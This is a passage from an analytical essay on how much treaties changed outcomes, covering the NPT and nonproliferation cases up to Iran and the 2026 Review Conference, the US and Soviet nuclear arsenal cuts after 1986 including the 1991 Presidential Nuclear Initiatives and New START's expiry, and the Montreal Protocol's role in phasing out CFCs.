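1 − (1 − 0.0665)¹⁰ ≈ 50% outside, and 1 − (1 − 0.0114)¹⁰ ≈ 11% inside.

This conversion wrongly assumes that states with the same treaty status all have the same chance of pursuing a weapon each year, whatever they did the year before. Weapons programmes last for years, and interest in them is concentrated in a few countries. Suppose a tenth of the states outside the treaty each had a 66.5% chance of pursuing a weapon in any year, and the rest had none. The average yearly chance would still be 6.65%, but only about 10% of the states would pursue a weapon over the decade, rather than 50%.

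Of 13 earlier quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu summarised, six found less proliferation among NPT members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The findings differ partly because governments hide their weapons programmes, so scholars disagree about which states had one and when it started or stopped. Very few states have ever built a bomb, so reclassifying one or two cases can change a study's conclusion.

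Bressler thinks the deeper problem is that better data might not help. Countries did not join the NPT at random, and he suggests that the treaty's effect may be "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that no available data can settle it. He still regards Fuhrmann and Lupu's result as strong evidence if the hidden differences between members and outsiders are modest, and their own checks suggest that such differences would have to be large to reverse it. These checks offer only limited reassurance, because the link between WTO membership and tax revenue, which Chaudoin and colleagues counted as false, also survived a check of this kind.

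Another weakness is the group of countries outside the treaty. By 2000 it included only Cuba, India, Israel and Pakistan, and all but Cuba had nuclear weapons. No member is similar enough to India to be a good match, so the estimate probably relies heavily on earlier years, when more countries were undecided about joining.

Other biases can make the treaty look less effective than it is. Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, argues that members are more likely to keep their promise when they see others keeping theirs. He supports this with Japan's changing deliberations about nuclear weapons and with statistics on members' weapons programmes. In another chapter, he makes a similar argument about joining, using Australia and Switzerland. If he is right, each new member also makes its neighbours a little less likely to want the bomb, even those outside the treaty. A comparison of members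 with outsiders misses that benefit because both groups receive it.

The treaty probably held some countries back, but the estimate of a sixfold difference could be far too high or far too low. The histories of particular countries are a better guide to what else influenced them.

### American pressure

The main rival explanation is that the United States stopped its friends from building bombs, and would have done so without the NPT. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), discussed in a published roundtable by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Nicholas Miller argues that American sanctions were effective. He says China's nuclear test in 1964 and India's in 1974 convinced Washington that one country's bomb would lead to others. In his account, sanctions then worked only if the threat was credible, because Congress had written it into law or Washington had already imposed sanctions, and if the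 target depended heavily on American trade, aid or troops.

South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, as the United States was withdrawing some of its troops from the country, and dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after Washington threatened the alliance. It ratified the NPT in 1975, in the middle of that dispute, so a statistical study could easily attribute the effect of American pressure to the treaty. The treaty added a lasting promise not to build nuclear weapons, with inspections, and a later government would have to break that promise in public.

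The treaty did less to restrain Taiwan, which ratified it in 1970 and pursued a weapon anyway. The United States made Taiwan stop in the late 1970s and again in 1988, after a senior scientist at Taiwan's nuclear institute defected. The scientist had been informing the CIA and supplied the decisive information. The treaty mostly gave the United States a promise it could hold Taiwan to.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan undid American pressure on Pakistan to end its nuclear programme. The United States cut off aid over the programme in 1979 but restored aid after the invasion, when it needed Pakistan's help, and Pakistan went on to build a bomb. Pakistan never joined the treaty. Had it been a member, it would have faced inspections that did not depend on American priorities, although those might not have stopped it either.

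It is harder to say whether Washington would have pressed its allies so hard without the treaty. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* points out that both superpowers wanted to preserve their nuclear duopoly and had strong reasons to restrain their allies. Coe, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, agrees about the motive but gives the treaty a larger role. If the United States had let its allies have the bomb, the Soviet Union would have done the same, and both would have lost influence. Neither could gain by restraining its allies unless the other also restrained its own. On this account, the NPT helped the two rivals make their restraint mutual, so the treaty and the pressure on allies can't be credited separately.

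That explanation fits the 1970s better than the 1990s. Bressler notes in a CSIS essay that members extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995, more than five years after the Berlin Wall fell, and that China, France, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Cold War.

### Changes of government

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six finished bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered their dismantling. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) notes that this was towards the end of apartheid. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, but the treaty had little to do with its decision to disarm. Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the government wanted to end its isolation. It may also have preferred not to leave the bombs to its successors.

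The NPT probably contributed little to South Africa's decision to disarm and much more to other governments' confidence that it had done so. Because South Africa had not tested a weapon before 1967, it could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear state, so it had to destroy its bombs first. Inspectors then examined its records and nuclear material. Without the inspections, other governments would have had only the word of a state that had kept the whole programme secret.

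Argentina and Brazil both ran secret enrichment programmes under military rule. Civilians took over in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites. In 1991 the two countries signed a binding treaty that set up a joint inspectorate, and by 1994 they had opened all their nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, so the NPT can't have caused this change. Civilian rule may not fully explain it either, because the military governments had already signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. The IAEA supplied experienced inspectors, and the two governments found it easier to accept checks on equal terms with a neighbour than under a treaty they considered discriminatory.

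### Inherited weapons

When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet warheads on their territory. Ukraine alone had about 1,900 long-range warheads, more than any country except Russia and the United States, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. In 1992 all three signed a binding protocol to the American-Soviet treaty on strategic arms that committed them to join the NPT as non-nuclear states. The last warheads were removed in 1996.

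Ukraine bargained longest before giving up the Soviet warheads on its territory. It obtained fuel for its power plants, American money, and a promise from the United States, Britain and Russia to respect its borders. They made that promise in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, whose legal force is still disputed. The United States and Russia both wanted the warheads moved to Russia and would have pressed for this without the NPT. But the treaty did not provide for new nuclear powers, so a Ukraine that kept its weapons would have had to stay outside it, with India, Israel and Pakistan, at a time when it badly needed recognition and aid. The treaty therefore made it clearer what Ukraine would lose by keeping the weapons, and probably increased that loss.

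Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. A government considering giving up nuclear weapons today has good reason to ask for more than a written assurance in return.

### Members that cheated

Iraq was a treaty member in good standing when it came close to building a bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kg that the IAEA considers enough for one weapon. Experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. The IAEA had been inspecting only the sites and material that Iraq declared. An unplanned event, the war over Kuwait, stopped the programme.

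The shock improved the treaty system. Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's board affirmed that inspectors must also look for material a state has not declared, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives them wider access. By the time of Bressler's essay, 133 countries had concluded one. The stronger system still has gaps. For example, inspectors largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

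North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found inconsistencies in its account of its plutonium, and the resulting crisis led to a non-binding accord with the United States in 1994 that froze its reactors. The accord collapsed, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Bressler writes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections. This record is less impressive than it looks, because a government can leave the treaty before building a bomb. In the 1990s, American intelligence also suspected that North Korea, then still in the treaty, already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The treaty exposed the programme early and may have helped delay it by several years, but it couldn't bring enough pressure to keep North Korea from leaving. A military strike was very dangerous because North Korean artillery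 could hit Seoul, and China kept North Korea's economy from collapsing.

### Iran and the 2026 Review Conference

Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 under the Shah. The government that took power in the 1979 revolution might not have done so, which makes Iran the most likely example of a member that came to regret joining. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed a secret enrichment site, and inspectors then documented the programme in detail. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the Council then imposed sanctions. It suspended them under the 2015 nuclear deal, a non-binding accord that limited Iran's enrichment, but they returned in 2025. For about two decades, other governments penalised Iran using evidence from inspectors, much as Bressler describes, and Iran did not build a bomb.

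That arrangement has since broken down. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. The 2006 report led to sanctions, but action is unlikely this time, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China opposed the vote and can veto any resolution.

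The bombing damaged Iran's facilities, but it also left inspectors knowing much less about what Iran has. The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says that the IAEA has not been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium since June 2025. Its inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station since then. Iran told the agency that talks on inspections can't go ahead while the American president is threatening further attacks, though it restated its commitment to resume them when conditions allow.

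Iranian politicians are openly discussing withdrawal. Lawmakers submitted a bill in September, according to state-run Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By November, members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, had joined the calls to reconsider membership, according to Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026). Iran was still a member then, about seventeen months after the first strikes. That could be because leaving would hurt Iran as much as the treaty's defenders say, or because membership now restricts it very little, since inspectors can't enter the sites that matter.

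The dispute also kept the NPT's five-yearly Review Conference in New York from agreeing on a final document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced the lack of consensus on 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line about Iran never seeking nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. This was the third conference in a row to fail, after 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and thinks these conferences should not focus on such issues. The divisions remained six months later, according to Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*.

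Viet had warned beforehand that the NPT might lose its credibility if another conference failed. But the conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without agreement, and no rush to build nuclear weapons followed, so failure to agree on a final document is a poor measure of whether the treaty restrains countries. Perceptions may still matter if Kaplow is right that members watch how others behave. An Iranian withdrawal would be a much stronger test of his argument than a failed conference. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would develop a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did.

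## What cut the nuclear arsenals after 1986?

The NPT obliges the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament, but it sets no numerical limits. Separate binding treaties between Washington and Moscow limited the two largest arsenals. The world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than four fifths since its peak in 1986, and the first treaty that required cuts came in 1987. The treaties may explain less of this fall than their timing suggests. Most of it happened in the 1990s, as Kristensen and colleagues point out, when the Soviet Union had just collapsed, and the treaties covered less of the arsenals than people tend to assume.

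### What the treaties counted

The size of an arsenal depends on which warheads one counts. At the start of 2026 the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads, which are those on missiles or at bomber bases. Its military stockpile, which also includes warheads in reserve, was about 3,700. Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement brought the total to 5,042. Experts also distinguish strategic weapons, which have the range to hit the other side's homeland, from tactical weapons meant for use in battle, such as nuclear artillery shells, mines and torpedoes.

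The treaties mostly limited missiles, bombers and deployed strategic warheads. The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It didn't cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles under the treaty, according to Global Zero's *From SALT to START*, but each could remove the warheads first and keep them. Some of the American warheads were reportedly still in storage in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*.

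Events outside the negotiations also contributed a lot to the INF Treaty. In 1979 NATO had decided to put new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, attributes the Soviet agreement to the arrival of those missiles and the change of Soviet leadership, with Gorbachev taking office in 1985. If that is right, the treaty needed the change of leadership, but a new leader alone would not have sent inspectors to watch the missiles being destroyed.

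START I, the strategic arms treaty of July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads "as counted using the agreement's rules", in the Arms Control Association's words. Under those rules, a bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many it had on board. Each side had to destroy its excess missiles, launchers and bombers, and inspectors checked that it did. The treaty did not take effect until December 1994, because the Soviet collapse had left strategic weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as well as Russia.

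New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in all, including empty ones. It again counted each bomber as one warhead. This rule is partly why Kristensen and colleagues can put deployed strategic warheads at 1,796 for Russia and 1,670 for the United States without accusing either country of a breach.

None of these treaties limited tactical warheads or warheads in reserve. Kristensen and Norris (2013) write in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that arms control agreements had traditionally not required countries to destroy warheads.

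### The American stockpile, year by year

The United States has published the size of its stockpile for every year from 1945 to 2023. The table uses figures from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). They are counts as of 30 September each year and exclude retired warheads.

| Period | US stockpile | Average fall per year | Arms control at the time |
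|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1987 | 31,255 to 23,575 | 384 | No treaty required cuts |
| 1987–1990 | 23,575 to 21,392 | 728 | INF Treaty signed and taking effect |
| 1990–1991 | 21,392 to 19,008 | 2,384 | START I signed, not in force |
| 1991–1994 | 19,008 to 10,979 | 2,676 | Presidential initiatives; START I still not in force |
| 1994–2003 | 10,979 to 10,027 | 106 | START I in force |
| 2003–2010 | 10,027 to 5,066 | 709 | Moscow Treaty |
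| 2010–2018 | 5,066 to 3,785 | 160 | New START |

The American stockpile peaked in 1967 and had shrunk by nearly a quarter before any treaty required a cut. The armed forces were retiring old weapons, including nuclear anti-aircraft missiles, faster than they added new ones. The world total kept rising until 1986 because the Soviet Union was still expanding its stockpile.

The stockpile then fell by almost half in four years, from 21,392 warheads in 1990 to 10,979 in 1994, before START I took effect. In the treaty's first nine years in force, the stockpile fell by less than a tenth, because the Pentagon kept in reserve many of the warheads it took off missiles.

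START I deserves credit for more than those nine years, because the United States began retiring some of the missiles it covered as soon as the treaty was signed. Young (2016), in *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*, attributes the fall in arsenals in the early 1990s mostly to a set of presidential announcements and partly to START I.

The other steep fall came under George W. Bush, mostly between 2003 and 2007. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was in force by then, but it limited only deployed strategic warheads, to between 1,700 and 2,200 on each side. Either government could have put the rest in storage, but Bush chose to retire thousands of them.

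Nobody outside the Russian government can draw up a similar table for the other large arsenal, because Moscow has never published its yearly totals.

### Three weeks in September 1991

On 19 August 1991, less than three weeks after Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush had signed START I, a group of senior Soviet officials confined Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and tried to take power. The coup collapsed on 21 August. While it lasted, American intelligence noticed what it called "anomalies" in the Soviet force that ran the long-range missiles. American officials did not know who controlled the nuclear weapons, and they were even less sure who would control them if the Soviet Union broke up. Tactical weapons worried them most, because there were thousands of them, many were small, and they seemed the easiest to steal.

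On 5 September Bush asked his advisers for new proposals on nuclear weapons. Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, came back with a package on 16 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, a report from the time. Bush announced the decisions on television on 27 September, 22 days after asking for proposals. Only a few officials took part, and the State Department, which normally runs arms negotiations, was kept out until the last moment.

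Bush promised to withdraw all American ground-launched tactical weapons from abroad and destroy them. Young puts the total at about 2,100 artillery shells and short-range missiles. Bush also took tactical nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and took strategic bombers off alert for the first time since 1957. He asked Gorbachev to take similar steps, but most of the American cuts did not depend on Gorbachev's response. Arms control experts call this a reciprocal unilateral measure, a step that one state takes on its own while inviting another to match it.

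Gorbachev answered on 5 October and went further than the Americans had expected. He promised to destroy all Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to move the tactical weapons on ships into storage. He also took 503 long-range missiles off alert and said he would cut strategic warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 that START I allowed. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, repeated these promises and added to them. The three sets of announcements, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, were not legally binding.

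START had taken nine years to negotiate, starting in June 1982. An official history by the U.S. Department of State describes a September 1989 meeting as one of the turning points, when the Soviet side stopped insisting on tying START to limits on American missile defence. Negotiators also had to settle how to count each type of weapon and what inspectors could see. Bush avoided these arguments by not negotiating, and he accepted the drawbacks because he thought the danger was urgent.

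The tactical weapons were withdrawn quickly. By July 1992 the United States had removed them all from South Korea and left only some bombs at air bases in Europe. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised in December 1991 to send the Soviet tactical weapons on their territory to Russia, and had done so by spring 1992. Removing the strategic warheads from Ukraine took four years longer.

Estimates of how many weapons the initiatives removed differ widely, mostly because the original size of the Soviet arsenal is uncertain. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, estimates that the two sides removed perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, estimate at least 25,000. By the estimates Corin cites, the American tactical arsenal fell from 7,165 in 1991 to 1,670 in 2001, and the Soviet, later Russian, one fell from between 15,000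 and 21,700 to 3,590. These estimates imply a total reduction of between about 16,900 and 23,600 weapons. Even the lower figure is more than the number of nuclear weapons any treaty has removed from service.

### What was ready before the coup

Three weeks was enough because people in Washington had been working on most of the ideas for years. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted to ban nuclear cruise missiles on ships since the mid-1980s, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* also recounts. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had asked his staff whether the army still needed nuclear artillery. They concluded that the army should give it up, because the shells were expensive and constantly caused problems, and conventional weapons had become accurate enough to do much of the same job. The Pentagon's civilian policy staff,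 led by Paul Wolfowitz, strongly opposed the idea, and it made no progress until the coup.

A Pentagon review of the nuclear war plan, finished in April 1991, had also found that the United States could cover its targets with far fewer strategic warheads. Bush could take the Minuteman II missiles off alert at once because START I had already marked them for destruction, and Gorbachev could describe his own cut as 1,000 warheads below the treaty's limit. Without the treaty, both announcements would have been harder to write and harder for the other side to interpret.

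The National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. That helps explain how Moscow could answer in eight days.

The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, had also collapsed. Some Soviet troops remained in eastern Germany, but Moscow could no longer mount the invasion of western Europe that NATO's nuclear artillery was meant to stop. Anti-nuclear feeling was growing in Germany and South Korea, which hosted some of the weapons. In July 1990 NATO had offered to remove its nuclear artillery shells from Europe if the Soviet Union did the same, once the two sides began talks on short-range weapons.

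So the coup probably decided the timing of the initiatives more than their content. It gave Bush a reason to overrule the objections that had blocked Powell and to skip the talks NATO had been planning. If the same coup had happened in 1983, with no war-plan review, no START text and the Warsaw Pact still intact, Reagan would very probably not have responded by giving up thousands of weapons.

### Would the weapons have gone anyway?

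Sceptics argue that the initiatives only announced cuts that would have happened anyway. Corin quotes the strongest version of this argument, from Alexei Arbatov, a Russian arms expert and member of parliament, who said in 1999 that the Soviet weapons would have been declared obsolete and dismantled without any pledge. This is plausible, because Soviet warheads had short service lives and Russia in the 1990s could not have afforded to rebuild 20,000 of them.

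The published counts allow a rough check on the American side. The United States had already retired several tactical weapons before Bush spoke, including its nuclear demolition charges. Its stockpile fell by 825 warheads in the year to September 1990 and by 2,384 in the year to September 1991, which ended three days after the speech. At the slower rate, the stockpile would have fallen to about 16,500 by 1994, and at the faster rate to about 11,900. It actually fell to 10,979. The initiatives, together with whatever START I contributed in those years, therefore removed about 900 to 5,600 warheads by 1994 that would otherwise have remained. As with the ozone models, the answer depends mostly on the assumed trend, and the counts don't show which trend is right.

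Even if Arbatov was right about the eventual number, the initiatives may have mattered because of when and where the weapons moved. Without them, a shell that Russia would have scrapped in 1999 could still have been in a depot in a collapsing republic in 1992. Sokov and Potter report that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition movement with an armed wing, tried to seize nuclear weapons in the early 1990s.

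The Soviet military had seen the same danger and had begun moving tactical weapons out of the smaller republics before the coup. Corin writes that by early 1991 the army had removed them from every republic except Russia and the three that also had strategic weapons, and concludes that many American fears were, in hindsight, exaggerated. Sokov and Potter think the removal was still unfinished in September. On either account, the initiatives sped up and extended something the army was already doing, and gave Gorbachev a respectable reason for it when he badly needed American goodwill.

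### Promises without inspectors

The initiatives included no inspections, data exchanges or starting totals, so nobody can fully check whether Russia kept its promises. The two sides soon discovered that they meant different things by "central storage". The Americans meant depots far from the ships and aircraft that could use the weapons, while the Russians meant any depot run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, including some on naval bases. Russia later announced that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75%, but that figure means little because the original number is secret. The American record also has discrepancies. Washington promised to destroy its 850 warheads for the Lance missile, but documents later showed that it had dismantled 1,170.

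In 2004 the Russian foreign ministry called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives a goodwill gesture rather than an obligation. The State Department complained in 2005 that Russia had not accounted for several types of weapon, but did not repeat the complaint in its 2017 report, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*. In 2018 the Russian ministry said the initiatives were still fully relevant.

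Gorbachev had seen the problem, and in his October 1991 answer he proposed talks on a binding treaty with verification for tactical weapons. The United States was not ready to negotiate one, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union no longer existed. There has been no treaty on these weapons since, which is a lasting drawback of how quickly the two sides acted in 1991.

The cuts have lasted fairly well, though. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,800 tactical warheads today, less than a sixth of the lowest estimate for 1991, which the Arms Control Association puts at 12,000. American officials predicted in 2020 that this number would grow significantly, but it has not yet done so, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The United States is departing from one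 part of Bush's announcement by developing a new nuclear cruise missile for the navy, due in 2034.

Binding treaties haven't proved more permanent than announcements. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and New START has expired. While in force, though, treaties give each side more information about what the other is doing than announcements do.

Two later presidents tried to repeat the method without a similar crisis. In November 2001 George W. Bush offered to cut the American strategic arsenal by two thirds and suggested that he and Vladimir Putin do it without a formal agreement. Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty, so they compromised on the very short Moscow Treaty. In 2013 Barack Obama proposed that both countries go about a third below the New START limit by joint declaration, which would have avoided a vote in the Senate.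 Russia refused to discuss it without also discussing missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Reciprocal unilateral measures seem to work when both governments already want to be rid of the weapons, as both did in 1991.

### New START as a test

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian strategic arsenals without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. Any change in the arsenals after that date is an imperfect measure of the treaty's effect, because the treaty had stopped working normally well before it ended.

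The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of Covid. In 2022 the United States tried to restart them and Russia refused. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, blaming American support for Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the limits but stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* describes. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification. Donald Trump first called this a good idea, then said in January 2026 that "if it expires, it expires". When the treaty expired, he rejected an extension and called for a better treaty. His administration wants China included, but China refuses to take part.

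Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official and critic of the treaty, argues in *No Extension of the New START Treaty* that it had come to restrict only the United States. Russia's deployed forces were already below the limits when the treaty took effect in 2011, so only the United States had to reduce, and after 2023 only the United States was fully keeping its side. Sceptics had argued earlier that Russia was likely to cut its forces with or without an agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). In the terms of the earlier sections, the treaty had little depth for Russia.

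The critics are right about 2011, and the treaty probably caused few Russian cuts, if any. But limits can also prevent increases. Without them, Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and another 200 to 300 to its submarines, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Even after Russia suspended the treaty, American reports for the next three years found no large-scale activity above the limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, according to one of them.

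Schneider thinks Russia could have loaded extra warheads in secret, because no American inspector had visited since March 2020. This is possible, since satellites can show how many silos and submarines there are but can't easily show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. But the published American assessments don't support it on the scale he fears.

If Russia did stay near the limits after inspections ended, it may have valued the American restraint it got in return. It may also have had more urgent uses for its money during the war in Ukraine, and SIPRI reports that sanctions and failed tests have caused problems for its newest missiles. Russia's restraint could therefore mean that the treaty worked or that it was never needed.

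Defenders of the treaty value the information it provided more than the cuts. Before the pandemic, the two sides carried out eighteen inspections a year. *Nukes Without Limits*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, collects four former officials' views on how useful these inspections were. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START talks, expects intelligence estimates to become less precise without them. He thinks commanders who face a wider range of possible threats will then ask for more weapons. The treaty also forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring satellites, some of which would give warning of an attack. If one of these satellites stops working, an analyst may now wonder whether an attack has begun. These benefits lower the risk of war without reducing the number of warheads, so they don't appear in stockpile figures.

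By the middle of 2026, the expiry of New START had led mainly to preparations rather than new deployments. Congress had provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to meet the treaty's limits, with work allowed from March. In June, SIPRI reported that both stockpiles had been roughly stable in 2025 and said it expected deployments on both sides to rise. Its warhead counts were from January, before the treaty ended, so they do not show the effect of the expiry. The United States could load its bombers within days or weeks, but arming more submarine missiles would take many months, and changing the land-based missiles would take longer.

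A rise, when it comes, will also be hard to attribute. China has about 620 warheads, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 by 2030. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the world's usable stockpiles at about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, around 130 more than a year earlier, mostly because of growth outside Russia and the United States. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that he favours a modest American increase because there are more Chinese targets to cover. Jane Vaynman, formerly of the State Department, replied that Russia and China would respond by increasing their own numbers. If Washington deploys more warheads next year, Long's reason for doing so would have applied even with New START still in force, though the treaty would have made it illegal to exceed its limit.

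## Would CFCs have been phased out without the Montreal Protocol?

The effect of the Montreal Protocol is easier to study than that of the nuclear treaties, which is hard to separate from the end of the Cold War. The Protocol covered only a few of the many chemicals that industry uses, so researchers can compare companies' work on CFC replacements with their work on similar chemicals unrelated to ozone. Unlike the arms treaties, the Protocol also penalized countries that stayed out.

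### From spray cans to a full ban

Companies began using CFCs in 1928 to replace poisonous or flammable refrigerants. CFCs were cheap and stable, and manufacturers soon used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioners, and to clean electronics. World production of the two main types reached about 813,000 tonnes in 1974. That year the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that the gases could break down ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields people from ultraviolet light.

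The first cuts in CFC production and use came without a treaty. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, as did Canada, Norway and Sweden. The European Community promised in 1980 to cap its CFC production capacity and cut its use of CFCs in aerosols by 30%. World CFC production fell by about 3.5% a year between 1974 and 1982 (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003, *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*).

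These cuts were easy, since a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant costs about as much as an aerosol. Governments did far less about other uses of CFCs. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a freeze on those uses, but industry blocked the plan. Chemical companies had started looking for substitutes in the late 1970s but mostly stopped around 1981, because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. From 1983 to 1987, world CFC production grew by about 6% a year.

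In March 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention, a treaty on the ozone layer that set no limits on CFCs, and planned to negotiate binding limits by 1987. Two months later British scientists reported the ozone hole, a drastic thinning of the ozone over Antarctica every spring. The discovery came after governments had scheduled the talks but before the CFC industry had stopped opposing limits. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, endorsed international limits in 1986, as did a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used the chemicals. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, attributes the change to the growing scientific evidence, though many people at the time suspected that DuPont hoped to dominate the market for substitutes.

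Even so, the negotiations could have failed. Dugoua retells two lucky events from the memoir of Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Ronald Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his administration and approved the treaty. Britain, the main European opponent, finished its term as president of the European Community, leaving Belgium, Denmark and Germany to lead for Europe.

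Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to cut CFCs by 50%. Scientists did not firmly link the ozone hole to CFCs until March 1988. In 1990 governments agreed on a full phase-out for rich countries, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward.

### A penalty and a payment

When a country cuts its CFCs alone, other countries benefit from the thicker ozone layer without making cuts themselves, and factories can move to a country without limits and sell their goods back. The treaty addressed both problems by restricting trade. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later stopped buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators. They also threatened to refuse goods made with CFCs, such as circuit boards, but never did. A country that stayed out would therefore lose customers, and more of them as membership grew.

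The trade restrictions were a weaker threat to China and India, which had large home markets and expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerator. Poorer countries already had ten extra years to meet the limits. In 1990 rich countries also agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

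The fund still operates. At their meeting in Kigali, members agreed to replenish it with $695 million, as EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports. It now also helps countries give up HFCs, which replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. It has approved plans to do so in 91 countries, at a cost of $174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

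### The case that the treaty changed little

The economist Scott Barrett gave the sceptics their theory in 1994. In his model every country pays for its own cuts, but all countries share the benefit. Suppose there are *N* identical countries. The cost of cutting one more tonne rises as a country cuts more, and the benefit of one more tonne falls, reaching zero when emissions stop. Let *r* be the slope of the cost line divided by the slope of the world's benefit line, so that a high *r* means that cuts are expensive. The share of emissions that countries choose to cut is then

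1 / (1 + *r*) if each acts alone, and *N* / (*N* + *r*) if they act in their joint interest.

With 100 countries and cheap cuts (*r* = 0.1), countries cut 91% acting alone and 99.9% acting together, so a treaty adds little. With expensive cuts (*r* = 10), they cut 9% alone and 91% together, so a treaty could achieve a great deal. But expensive cuts tempt countries to stay out and let others do the work, and a large agreement collapses. Barrett concluded that large agreements last only when cuts are cheap, which is when countries need them least. He and others cited the Montreal Protocol as an example.

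In 1987 the EPA estimated that the treaty's benefits to the United States, mostly from preventing cancers, would far exceed the cost to industry. A government that believed this seemed to have good reason to act even if no other country did.

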